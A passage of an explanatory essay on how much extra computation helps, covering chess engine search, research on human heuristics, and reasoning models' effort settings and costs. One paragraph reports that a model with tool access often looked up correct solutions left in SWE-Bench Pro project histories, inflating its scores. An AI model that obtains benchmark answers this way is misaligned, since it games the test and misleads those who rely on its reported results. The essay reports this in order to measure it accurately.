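A program can find the same move without examining every position. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move loses a rook to one reply. It can reject the second move without examining the other 29 replies, a method called alpha–beta pruning. If the program always happens to try the best moves first, it examines only about $30^{d/2}$ positions, so a millionfold increase in computation adds about 8.1 plies.

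Modern engines also cut short lines that merely look unpromising, at the risk of missing something. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, lists how many positions different versions examined from the starting position. Stockfish 17 reached a depth of 20 after about 631,000 positions and a depth of 40 after about 41 million, so each extra ply took about 23% more positions on average. These depths are nominal, because the engine searches most lines less deeply. Selective search reduces the factor by which each extra ply multiplies the work, but depth still grows only with the logarithm of computation.

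### Why a few more plies can win the game

Searching four plies deeper takes a million times as much computation, but in chess even a slightly better move can turn a loss into a win. In the position with the exposed king, for example, looking too few plies ahead loses the game. The web game is more forgiving, since a slightly better route earns only slightly more points.

Two players who judge positions equally well will choose equally good moves in most positions, even if one looks a few plies further ahead. Suppose that on 3% of moves, the player who looks less far ahead makes a decisive mistake that the other would have avoided. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance of at least one such mistake is $1 - 0.97^{40}$, or about 70%.

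In one test on the Stockfish wiki, a copy of the program with eight times as much time as its opponent, another copy, won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five. Examining eight times as many positions adds only five or six plies of nominal depth in Stockfish 10.

### What a doubling of search is worth

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

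$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a neural network to play chess and measured its strength with different amounts of search. Each search follows one line of play to a new position, which the network then evaluates. The last column shows the gain per doubling of search, calculated by dividing the gain from each tenfold increase by 3.3, the number of doublings in a tenfold increase.

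| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The gain from each doubling shrinks but remains substantial. By the Elo formula, the last tenfold increase would give the network an expected score of 69% against the same network without that increase. The gains may shrink partly because the network examined several lines at once in the two largest searches, which can make each search less useful. The ratings come from matches of 100 games against Stockfish 13 and aren't directly comparable with human ratings.

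Other engines show a similar decline. The Chessprogramming wiki reports a test of the engine Komodo 9 in which doubling the time from 10 to 20 seconds per game, plus a small allowance per move, added 144 points. The next two doublings added 133 and 112. In the match between two copies of Stockfish, the copy that started with eight minutes per game gained 218 points over the copy that started with one, an average of about 73 per doubling.

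Ratings can also understate how much an engine has improved, because a very strong opponent often already plays well enough to draw. With equal time, starting from a minute per game, Stockfish 17 outscored Stockfish 14 by 72 rating points from ordinary openings, and by 164 from openings that gave one side an advantage and so produced fewer draws.

None of this evidence shows how much people gain from each doubling of thinking time. The human studies measure blunders, pawns lost, and moves better or worse than an engine's, and they mostly compare players who chose how long to think. They do show that extra time helps people, but a person who thinks for twice as long can't spread the work over more processors or examine millions of positions without tiring.

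### Deep Blue and the computation done beforehand

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), it could calculate 200 million positions per second. In the 2019 talk mentioned earlier, Griffiths put Kasparov's speed at perhaps three moves per second and Deep Blue's at about 100,000, though the figure for Deep Blue is far too low. If the figure for Kasparov is about right, Deep Blue examined nearly 70 million times as many positions per second as he did. With 30 legal moves per position, that allows 5.3 extra plies of exhaustive search, or 10.6 with ideal pruning.

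Yet the match was close, with Deep Blue winning two games, losing one and drawing three. Kasparov must have made up for most of the difference by knowing which few moves deserved attention and judging the resulting positions well. Engines have since become much stronger than people. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,547 in 2021, while the world champion Magnus Carlsen was rated 2,872 in 2020, although engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

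Kasparov's judgement came from years of study and play, so he had done much of the thinking behind his moves before the match. Chess programs can also do much of their computation in advance. Braun's network started with random settings and learned by playing 3.25 million games against itself. Before each move, it searched several hundred lines, and this usually produced a better choice than its initial output. Training then adjusted the network so that its initial output in similar positions would be closer to the result of the search. The next round of searches started from this improved output and could find still better moves.

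A better network can replace a great deal of search during the game. Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. This small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the full network reached 2,925 with only 1,000. The full network's time advantage is less than a hundredfold because the small network runs faster. In an earlier comparison, a network about the size of the small one completed about three times as many searches as a larger one in the same time. When both of Braun's networks went from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move, the gap between them narrowed only from 417 points to 378.

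Improvements to a program can have a similar effect. The Stockfish wiki estimates that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in very fast games, and about 16 times as much in somewhat slower ones.

Training has diminishing returns too. When Braun continued training, the network's progress levelled off, and a larger network matched its strength but didn't surpass it. Braun expects more of the same training to add tens of points rather than hundreds. He suggests that larger gains would require changes such as a much bigger network or deeper searches during training.

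The training took 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, which would cost about $43 to rent, and used roughly 100 billion searches. At 100,000 searches per move, the finished network would use that many in about 19,000 average-length games. The network can use what it learned in training in every later game, whereas computation during play has to be repeated for every move.

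## How close people really come to the bounded optimum

A model can describe people's thinking quite well even when they score far below the bounded optimum. In the web game with a fee for each click, people chose sensible places to look but earned only 70% of the best policy's score. An agent could make up such a shortfall by using a better procedure, with no more computation than a person uses. So one needs to know how large the shortfall is before asking what extra computation would add. Several criticisms of resource rationality suggest that the shortfall could be large or even impossible to measure.

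### Almost any choice is optimal at some price of time

The bounded optimum depends on what thinking costs and which mental steps a brain can carry out, and researchers often have to guess both. The laptop buyer shows how much the guess matters, because the best procedure depends on what the buyer's time is worth:

| Value of the buyer's time, per minute | Best procedure |
|---|---|
| Less than $0.50 | Compare all twelve features |
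| $0.50 to $3.33 | Compare prices and battery life |
| $3.33 to $10 | Compare prices |
| More than $10 | Pick at random |

A researcher who infers the value of time from the buyer's behaviour can therefore call any of the four procedures optimal. The researcher has even more freedom in choosing which mental steps to model.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must either have evidence for the limits they assume or test them. Suppose a buyer compares only prices, and a researcher concludes that the buyer's time is worth $5 a minute. If every gain in the original example doubled, a buyer whose time was worth that much would do best to compare battery life as well. If the buyer still compared only prices, that would count against the researcher's explanation. The bus experiments, which varied the penalties for time and error, were a test of this kind.

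Lieder and Griffiths accept that researchers still lack a principled way to identify the brain's limits. A low score could come from a poor strategy, a tight limit, or both. They suggest separating the two by assuming that people use the best strategy available and inferring the limits from that assumption. This may be a good way to learn about the limits, but it can't test whether people use the best strategy, because it assumes they do.

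### A method for studying the mind

In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, their reply to critics, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe resource-rational analysis as an advance in method. Some critics had read their original article as an argument that people are rational. Lieder and Griffiths agree that the method couldn't prove people resource-rational even if they were. Its successes show only that assuming resource-rationality is useful for finding out how the mind works. They also accept that people may be far from rational in some situations.

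Lieder and Griffiths argue that one should judge a heuristic by its average result across all the situations a person might meet, so examples of bad decisions don't establish how close people come to the bounded optimum. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes overthink and sometimes act on impulse. Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that human memory may suit old problems such as finding one's way better than new ones such as memorising ten-digit numbers.

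This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the claim very hard to test, since nobody can list every situation that people and their ancestors have faced. The defence also allows that people may fall far short of the optimum on modern problems, because a heuristic that was ideal for the environment that shaped it may work poorly for comparing mortgages.

The published successes may also be unrepresentative. Lieder and Griffiths think it plausible that researchers are more likely to publish an analysis when the behaviour turns out to be roughly resource-rational, although they had seen no evidence of this.

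### Why evolution may not have found the best heuristic

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that crediting evolution with people's good heuristics, as Lieder and Griffiths do, only moves the difficulty of finding these heuristics from the individual to evolution.

The large number of possible heuristics doesn't by itself make it hard to choose among them. In the grid of disks, a method found the best path without adding up every path. How hard it is to find heuristics depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

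Rich and colleagues state the problem as follows. A creature meets situations $s$ from a set $S$ and perceives each one as $p(s)$. Its decision procedures $C$ then choose what to do, and $m$ measures how good that choice is, from 0 to 1. Evolution has to find procedures of a given kind that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\, s\big) \ge v_{\min} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{cost}(C) \le d_{\max}$$

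Here $v_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable average quality and $d_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable cost. Rich and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational heuristics, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems. They proved the same for toolboxes of simple rules like Gigerenzer's and for minds made entirely of specialised modules.

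The proof starts from a puzzle called exact cover, which asks whether one can pick sets from a list of three-item sets so that every item appears exactly once. With the items 1 to 6 and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, one can pick the first and the last. With hundreds of sets, no known method is always fast. Rich and colleagues showed how to translate any such puzzle quickly into a problem of finding decision procedures, so that solving the second problem also solves the first. A fast general method for finding heuristics would therefore also solve exact cover quickly, which computer scientists generally assume is impossible.

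The result holds even without requiring perfection, because $v_{\min}$ can be well below 1. Rich and colleagues also argue that evolution can't escape the problem by searching at random, because random search faces the same limits. By contrast, an agent that calculates the expected utility of every action is easy to design, because a short program can describe the calculation. But that agent would need an astronomical amount of time for many of its decisions.

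The proof concerns methods that must work in every possible world, not only in the one where people evolved. Rich and colleagues suggest that the real world may be "friendly", meaning that it mostly presents problems a mind can solve, though they say this isn't yet an explanation. The proof doesn't show how good people's heuristics are, but it does undermine the argument that they must be nearly the best because evolution has had so long to find them. To learn how far people fall short, researchers have to compare people's scores with those of better procedures.

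### People's gambles and a machine's

In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022), Krueger, Callaway and colleagues made this comparison with 2,368 people online. In each of 20 rounds, participants chose one of six gambles. They knew the probabilities of four possible outcomes, but not what each gamble would pay under each outcome. They could click to reveal any of these 24 payoffs, losing between zero and eight points per click depending on the version of the game. The 50 versions also differed in the size of the payoffs and in how unequal the probabilities were. The payoffs averaged zero, so someone who gambled at random would earn nothing on average.

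People can often do better by ignoring most of the payoffs. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 70% and the others have 10% each, and the payoffs have a standard deviation of 75 points, as in the low-stakes versions. Someone who reveals all 24 payoffs and picks the best gamble earns 68.5 points on average before fees. Someone who reveals only the six payoffs for the likeliest outcome earns 66.5. With a fee of one point per click, the first person keeps 44.5 points and the second 60.5.

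Krueger and colleagues used a machine-learning program to search for the strategy with the best score after fees in each version. The program rediscovered the six-click strategy, a form of take-the-best, and usually looked at nearly everything when clicks were free. It also found two strategies that psychologists had overlooked. One is to check payoffs for the most likely outcome and stop as soon as one is high enough. The other is to then check the most promising gambles on the second most likely outcome.

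People used all these strategies too and adapted them in the right direction. For example, they clicked less when clicks cost more and clicked more when the stakes were higher. But they earned only 57.1% as many points as the program's strategies did.

| Reason for the shortfall | Share of it |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong strategy for the round | 63.0% |
| Clicking too little | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right strategy badly | 7.2% |
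| Not picking the gamble that looked best | 6.8% |

More than half of the loss in the top row came from rounds in which people should have looked before gambling but didn't look at anything. In the example above, the first click would have raised their expected score by 21 points for a fee of at most eight.

Some of these people may not have been trying. About a sixth of participants gambled blindly in more than half of their rounds. Krueger and colleagues also compared rewards before fees, and by this measure people earned 60.9% as much as the program, or 71.2% without the frequent blind gamblers. People may also have clicked too little because of something the model leaves out, such as the effort of clicking and reading. If this acted like an extra fee of 2.1 points per click, it would explain why people clicked 3.8 times fewer per round than the program. But even then, it would account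 for less than a quarter of the shortfall.

The journal version of the study, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), concludes that people generally make good use of their limited cognitive resources. This fairly describes how they adapted their strategies, but it makes their earnings sound better than they were.

The reported losses also allow a comparison with someone who sees every payoff for free:

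| Who chooses | Share of the highest possible reward, before fees |
|---|---|
| People | 54% |
| Program, with as few clicks as people on average | 81% |
| Program, with as many clicks as the fees justify | 89% |
| Someone who sees every payoff | 100% |

People could therefore gain up to 46 percentage points. They could gain 27 of these without clicking more, by clicking in better places and at better times. Another eight would come from clicking as much as the fees justify, and only the last 11 would require seeing everything.

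In other tasks, people think too much. In experiments on quick perceptual choices that Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen reviewed in 2014, people often gathered more evidence before each choice than would have maximized their reward over time. People also clicked too often in the web game when the fee was five points and the rewards were small.

### Teaching people a better strategy

Teaching people a better strategy should raise their scores if they fall short because they don't know one, but it shouldn't help much if they already use the best strategy their brains can manage.

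Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, tried this with a version of the web game in which each click cost $1 of game money. They computed the value of every possible click, and a computer tutor used these values to give feedback on each click a learner made. After a poor click, the learner had to wait, and the tutor highlighted the positions that would have been better. Other participants practised without feedback or were told only whether they had moved in the right direction. Everyone then played without help. A score of 0 is what a random route would earn, and 100 is what the best policy would earn after click fees.

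In the first experiment, the largest rewards, of up to 48 points, were on the last step, so the best policy was to look at end positions first and stop after finding a 48. People who had practised alone scored 77.0, and those who had worked with the tutor scored 94.4. Feedback on moves didn't help, and people who received it scored 73.5. Those who had worked with the tutor looked at an end position first in 97.7% of rounds, compared with 66.1% for those who had practised alone, and this difference explained the whole improvement.

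*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* tests a simpler form of help. Its program turns the best policy into a short flowchart, which some participants could use while they played. In the version with large final rewards, the flowchart amounts to little more than checking end positions until a 48 appears. In simulations, this rule scored 39.2 points per round, compared with 40.0 for the full policy. People who played without the flowchart scored 33.3, about 15% less than the rule.

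The table shows scores as percentages of the best policy's score. The tutor's results are averages and the flowchart's are medians, and each row compares separate groups of people.

| Task | Help | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, largest rewards on the last step | Tutor | 77.0 | 94.4 |
| Same | Flowchart | 83.2 | 92.1 |
| Web, largest rewards on the first step | Flowchart | 75.8 | 81.1 |
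| Web, similar rewards on every step | Tutor | 59.0 | 77.2 |
| Same | Flowchart | 42.9 | 66.5 |
| Five-step flight plan, after training on the web | Tutor | 57.5 | 74.6 |
| Same, a day after training | Tutor | 57.6 | 81.2 |
| Road trip, after training on the web | Tutor | 43.9 | 52.2 |

Only the difference in the third row is small enough to be due to chance. Participants with a flowchart earned their bonus by following it, while the others earned theirs by scoring well, so the flowchart results show that people can carry out a better strategy, but not that they would choose to. The tutor's results don't have this limitation.

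How close people come to the bounded optimum varies between studies, even of the same game. When rewards were similar on every step, people without help reached 43% of the best policy's score in one study, 59% in another and 70% in the earlier study of the web game. The groups differed in their instructions, pay and practice, and probably in how hard they tried.

The training helped less in the road trip, which looked very different from the web. In a further experiment, Callaway and colleagues found that people kept using the strategy in a new environment where it had no particular advantage. They had learned one good procedure but not how to find the best one for a new problem.

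Longer plans are harder to teach because a computer must first find a good strategy, and with earlier methods the time needed grew exponentially with the size of the problem. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) made the search manageable by splitting each problem into choosing a destination and then choosing a route to it. Teaching people the resulting strategies improved their decisions on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead, where earlier approaches had brought no improvement.

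### Headroom that needs no extra computation

The flowchart experiments used the same webs for which the value of free clicks is known, so all the levels can go on one scale, in points per round:

| | Largest rewards last | Largest rewards first | Similar rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 33.3 | 22.9 | 4.0 |
| People with a flowchart | 36.8 | 24.5 | 6.2 |
| Best policy after fees | 40.0 | 30.1 | 9.3 |
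| Free clicks | 45.3 | 34.7 | 15.3 |

In the first column, people without help have a headroom of about 12 points. A planner who paid the same fee per click but chose the best clicks would gain 6.7 of those points, or 56%. The share is 61% in the second column and 47% in the third. So roughly half of the headroom in these games comes from people's procedures rather than from the fees.

These shares are upper estimates if clicking and reading take effort that the fees leave out. A person's true bounded optimum would then be lower than the table suggests, and lowering the fees and effort of thinking would account for more of the possible improvement.

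Finding a better procedure also takes computation. For each of the 50 gambling games, Krueger and colleagues' program tried 500 settings of its strategy and tested each setting on 10,000 simulated decisions, which makes five million decisions per game. Like training a chess network, this search is needed only once for each kind of problem.

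## Reasoning models given more or less time to think

People who scored badly in the planning and gambling games may have used a poor procedure, thought too little, or both. Researchers can't hold a person's knowledge fixed and change only how much they compute, but they can come close to doing this with a language model.

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, usually because its developers rewarded correct answers during training. The network is the same whether it writes 100 tokens of reasoning or 100,000, so a user can change how much it computes without changing what it has learned.

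### Longer reasoning, votes and checkers

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model write longer reasoning. Many developers offer an effort setting for this, with levels such as "low", "high" and "max". A user can also have the model attempt a question several times and take the most common answer. If a checker is available, such as a program that verifies proofs or tests code, the user can instead keep any attempt that passes.

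Voting and checking give very different results. Suppose that attempts at a question are independent and that every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. The table shows how the accuracy of the final answer depends on the accuracy of a single attempt.

| Attempts | Vote, 60% right | Vote, 40% right | Checker, 40% right | Checker, 5% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 78% | 14% |
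| 11 | 75% | 25% | 99.6% | 43% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | nearly 100% | 99% |

When a model answers each question many times and the most common answer is chosen, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. More samples can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, just as imagining more reigns can't correct a person's false belief about how long pharaohs ruled. If a checker can recognize a correct answer, the model needs to produce it only once.

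When a checker can verify answers, many short attempts can replace one long one. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a reasoning model this way on two sets of theorems. On the first set, short attempts without written reasoning solved 36.4% of the problems using about 190,000 tokens in total, while one long attempt per problem solved 34.8% using 744,000. On the second set, short attempts solved 6.9% with about a quarter of the tokens that long ones used to solve 5.5%.

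### Where accuracy rises, levels off or falls

The benefit of longer reasoning depends heavily on the problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, reports accuracy on eight benchmarks at different effort settings. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on the very hard contest problems in MathArena Apex. It hardly changed on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, which the model already answered well.

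A very small token budget can be enough for routine mathematics. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that accuracy on two standard problem sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, barely changed as the budget rose above 256 tokens. On AIME, a harder contest for American high-school students, accuracy never stabilized, because some attempts failed to reach a conclusion at any budget.

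Between these extremes, each increase in reasoning usually adds less accuracy than the one before. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, found that more effort consistently raised accuracy, but with diminishing returns. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found sharply diminishing returns beyond a moderate effort level in every model family it compared. Maximum effort lowered accuracy in a few cases, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond.

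These curves partly reflect how concisely a model writes. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models under token limits. With no fixed limit, the models averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens. Accuracy dropped substantially under tight limits, but models that normally wrote less tended to lose less. A limit of 2,000 tokens may therefore cut one model off halfway through a calculation that another could finish.

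Longer reasoning seems to help less with judgement calls. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgement in long research and engineering tasks. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting brought no clear gain (95% interval −3.2 to +2.8 percentage points). A second model, Luna, improved from 43.8% to 54.5% on the research questions but not on the engineering ones. Both models wrote the most reasoning on the group of questions they answered worst, where accuracy was between 13% and 23%.

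More reasoning can also make models less biased by nudges, which are changes in how options are presented, such as selecting one in advance. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports this effect in the strongest models, though they were not immune. When an option was preselected, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at its low reasoning setting as at its minimal setting, and about 100 times as much at its medium setting. Whether the extra reasoning is worth that cost depends on how much worse the nudged choices are.

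Reasoning models sometimes answer more accurately when they reason less. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes problems designed to find such cases. In one, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning.

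Gema and colleagues also sorted five answers to each question by length. When the questions included five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning does harm, because confusion could make an answer both longer and wrong. R1's accuracy didn't show this decline when they varied the requested length, whereas Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell with length in both tests.

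In another task, models predicted students' grades. When they reasoned for longer, some moved away from a sensible first guess and relied on plausible but irrelevant cues, much as a regression fitted to a small sample gives weight to chance patterns. Showing the models a few solved examples largely corrected this. On ordinary arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did no harm.

### Paying for thought that a task doesn't need

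A user pays for a model's reasoning in money and also in waiting time. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, put both in dollars:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{price of the tokens} + \frac{w\,N}{3600\,r}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $r$ is how many it writes per second, and $w$ is the user's hourly wage, which they set at the American average of $33.54. At 50 tokens per second, waiting for 10,000 tokens costs $1.86. When they compared settings for GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer terminal tasks, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting.

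Sun and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics, science and two kinds of computer work. They looked separately at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort can't improve the result. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, raising GPT-5.6-sol from low to "xhigh" effort increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

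Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. On one group of tasks that were always solved, GPT-5.6-luna took an average of 21.5 steps without reasoning and 5.4 at low reasoning effort. The model rereads the growing record of its work at each step, so working without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each task ran only once per setting. In a separate check with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The result is therefore better evidence that the extra effort didn't help than that it did harm.

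Extra effort can also change what information a model uses. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project histories contained the correct solutions. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the histories and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. When a model has tools, some of the apparent gain from more reasoning can come from finding the answer instead of working it out.

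A good policy would use high effort only where it helps. When Sun and colleagues let models choose an effort level after reading the task, the models did no better overall than random assignment. Starting at the lowest level and moving to the highest only after a checker rejected the result worked much better. The table shows this policy's results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Success at one fixed level | Success when starting low | Change in cost |
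|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

Four of the other five models also solved more tasks but cost more, while GPT-5.6-terra solved more and cost less. The median saving was 25% on mathematics questions and 41% on science questions. The higher success rates aren't surprising, since the policy gets a second attempt and a reliable checker, which many real tasks lack.

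Models also divide a limited budget badly among problems. An exam-taker does best by spending each extra minute on the question where it adds the most expected points. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models several questions with visible point values and one shared token budget, and concluded that they fail to ration their reasoning. In *R³-Bench* (2026), where six problems shared a budget, token use depended more on the order of the problems than on their value. Six models got an average of 1.16 fewer answers right than the best division of the same budget would have allowed. That comparison uses hindsight about which problems each model could solve, so no real policy could recover the whole difference.

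### Changing strategy as problems grow

Models do adapt their methods within a single problem. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave four models 3,000 puzzles in which two hidden variables determine an outcome. A lamp, for instance, might depend on two of several switches. The model receives the rule, such as that both switches must be on, and a record of switch settings and whether the lamp was lit. It must work out which two switches matter.

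A solver can check one pair of switches at a time against the whole record, or go through the record line by line and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit. There are only three possible pairs with three switches, but 120 with 16. Another language model classified the strategies from the written reasoning, and its labels matched human labels 86% of the time. Models mostly tested pairs in small puzzles and moved towards elimination in larger ones.

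DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but can write out steps, lost accuracy on large puzzles with harder rules. Writing out the steps still helped V3, because its accuracy quickly approached chance or zero when it had to answer directly.

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning even when training doesn't reward saving computation. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that models adapt their strategies to the problem. They didn't set a cost of computation or calculate the best strategy under it, so we can't tell whether the models switched strategies at the right point. A model rewarded only for correct answers might switch because checking 120 pairs creates more chances for mistakes.

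The models used elimination less under a rule called XOR, which lights the lamp when exactly one of the two switches is on. Hu and colleagues suggest that each observation then rules out too little to make elimination worthwhile. But with eight of 16 switches on, an observation rules out more pairs on average under XOR than when both switches must be on. Under XOR, it rules out 56 of the 120 pairs if the lamp is lit and 64 if it is unlit. If both switches must be on, a lit lamp rules out 92 pairs and an unlit one 28, for an average of about 43.

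Elimination under XOR may be harder for a different reason. If both switches must be on, a lit lamp rules out every switch that is off, so the solver can keep a short list of single switches. Under XOR, no single switch can be ruled out, so the solver has to keep track of pairs. This still fits a trade-off between strategies, but the model may be limited by how much it can keep track of rather than by how much computation the strategy takes. Hu and colleagues note that long reasoning may reflect such a limit instead of a deliberate use of resources. To test their claim, one could make a model use both strategies on the same puzzles, penalize each token, and see whether it picks the better one when free to choose.

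### When people and models both think for longer

In 2025 the neuroscientist Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared people and reasoning models on seven types of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the models generated more tokens on problems that took people longer, although their developers hadn't aimed for this. Hu and Wang (2026) note in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that for DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between human time and token count was 0.57 among problems of the same type and 0.97 across the seven types. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar relationship when people and models looked for explanations.

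The match suggests that people and models both use more computation on harder problems. But thinking longer about a hard problem doesn't necessarily help, because the person or model may be unable to solve it anyway.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning the model gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the tasks, including a condition with no reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six, so most of the reasoning on those five had little benefit. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write longer texts for harder problems because the two occurred together in its training data.

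Hu and Wang tested gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version of it. The effort setting, which they describe as an upper limit on the length of reasoning, hardly changed that length on arithmetic. Comparing low effort with high effort therefore reveals little on such tasks, but this objection doesn't apply to the condition without any reasoning. Harder sums drew longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons, so length seems to follow difficulty, even where the extra text adds little to accuracy. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a study of mathematics problems in which 30% to 60% of models' reasoning steps had minimal effect on their answers.

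*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The main test used 400 visual puzzles that involve inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. Successful human attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

Some people evidently gave up early, since the fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Failed model attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful ones of the same length.

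Wang's comparison is between different models, because each model attempted each puzzle only once. The models that solved more puzzles might have written less, so the comparison doesn't establish that people stop when a puzzle is hopeless while models keep going. On a relational reasoning task, separate analyses found that successful attempts were longer for both people and models, though each model made only five to eight errors. *How AI agents search* found that correct answers from search agents usually came with shorter records of their work, but the differences were generally small.

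Long failures don't prove that the thinking was wasted either, as Wang notes. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, and a step that costs one cent raises the chance of success from 20% to 25%. The step is worth taking because it adds five cents of expected value, but the attempt will still fail three times out of four. Wang proposes running the same model on the same puzzle many times with randomly assigned budgets, which would directly measure whether longer attempts succeed more often.

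### Training models to stop

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed using the value of computation to decide when a language model should stop reasoning. The model can't calculate this value exactly while reasoning, so developers have to teach it a rule that approximates the value.

One way is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward during training. If a correct answer earns one point and the penalty is 0.00001 per token, another 10,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Sun and colleagues report that the developers of the model Inkling use a per-token penalty together with an adjustable effort level. Kimi K3's developers penalise attempts that exceed a budget set for each problem. Such training gives models the incentive that was missing in the switch puzzles, but it doesn't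 guarantee that they respond well to it on every task. Sun and colleagues included both models in their tests, where higher effort often led to unnecessary computation.

Penalising length need not reduce accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about sound. Its accuracy peaked at 76.5% without a penalty for overlong reasoning and reached 77.1% with one, using much shorter reasoning of 35 to 40 tokens.

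A question that combines two unrelated problems should need roughly as much reasoning as the two problems need in total when asked separately. The Decoder describes how Zhang and colleagues trained models on examples that followed this rule, so that the models would divide their effort more consistently. A small model's deviation from the rule fell by 40.5%, and its accuracy improved on all six mathematics and science benchmarks. A larger model's accuracy rose by five points on average.

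A separate program can set how much effort an agent puts into each step of a multi-step task. Yin and Feng's *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) cites one such method, Ares, which used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. Their own method estimates which files a task needs, tries the smallest plausible change, and looks further only if a check fails. It solved all 121 simulated programming tasks with 91% fewer tokens than an agent that first read as much as possible, but reduced costs by only 16% compared with a stronger method that already adapted its reading to the task. In a test with a real model, there was less unnecessary reading than in the simulation.

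## Forecasting and mathematics: large computing budgets on problems people already work on

When reasoning models could write for longer, they improved greatly on very hard contest problems but much less on judgement calls. Forecasting and research mathematics show the same contrast on a larger scale. In both fields, developers now use far more computation on a question than a person could, and the results can be compared with those of the best people.

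### How chance limits a forecast

Forecasters often measure their accuracy by squared error. Someone who gives an event a probability of $f$ gets an error of $(1-f)^2$ if it happens and $f^2$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, then

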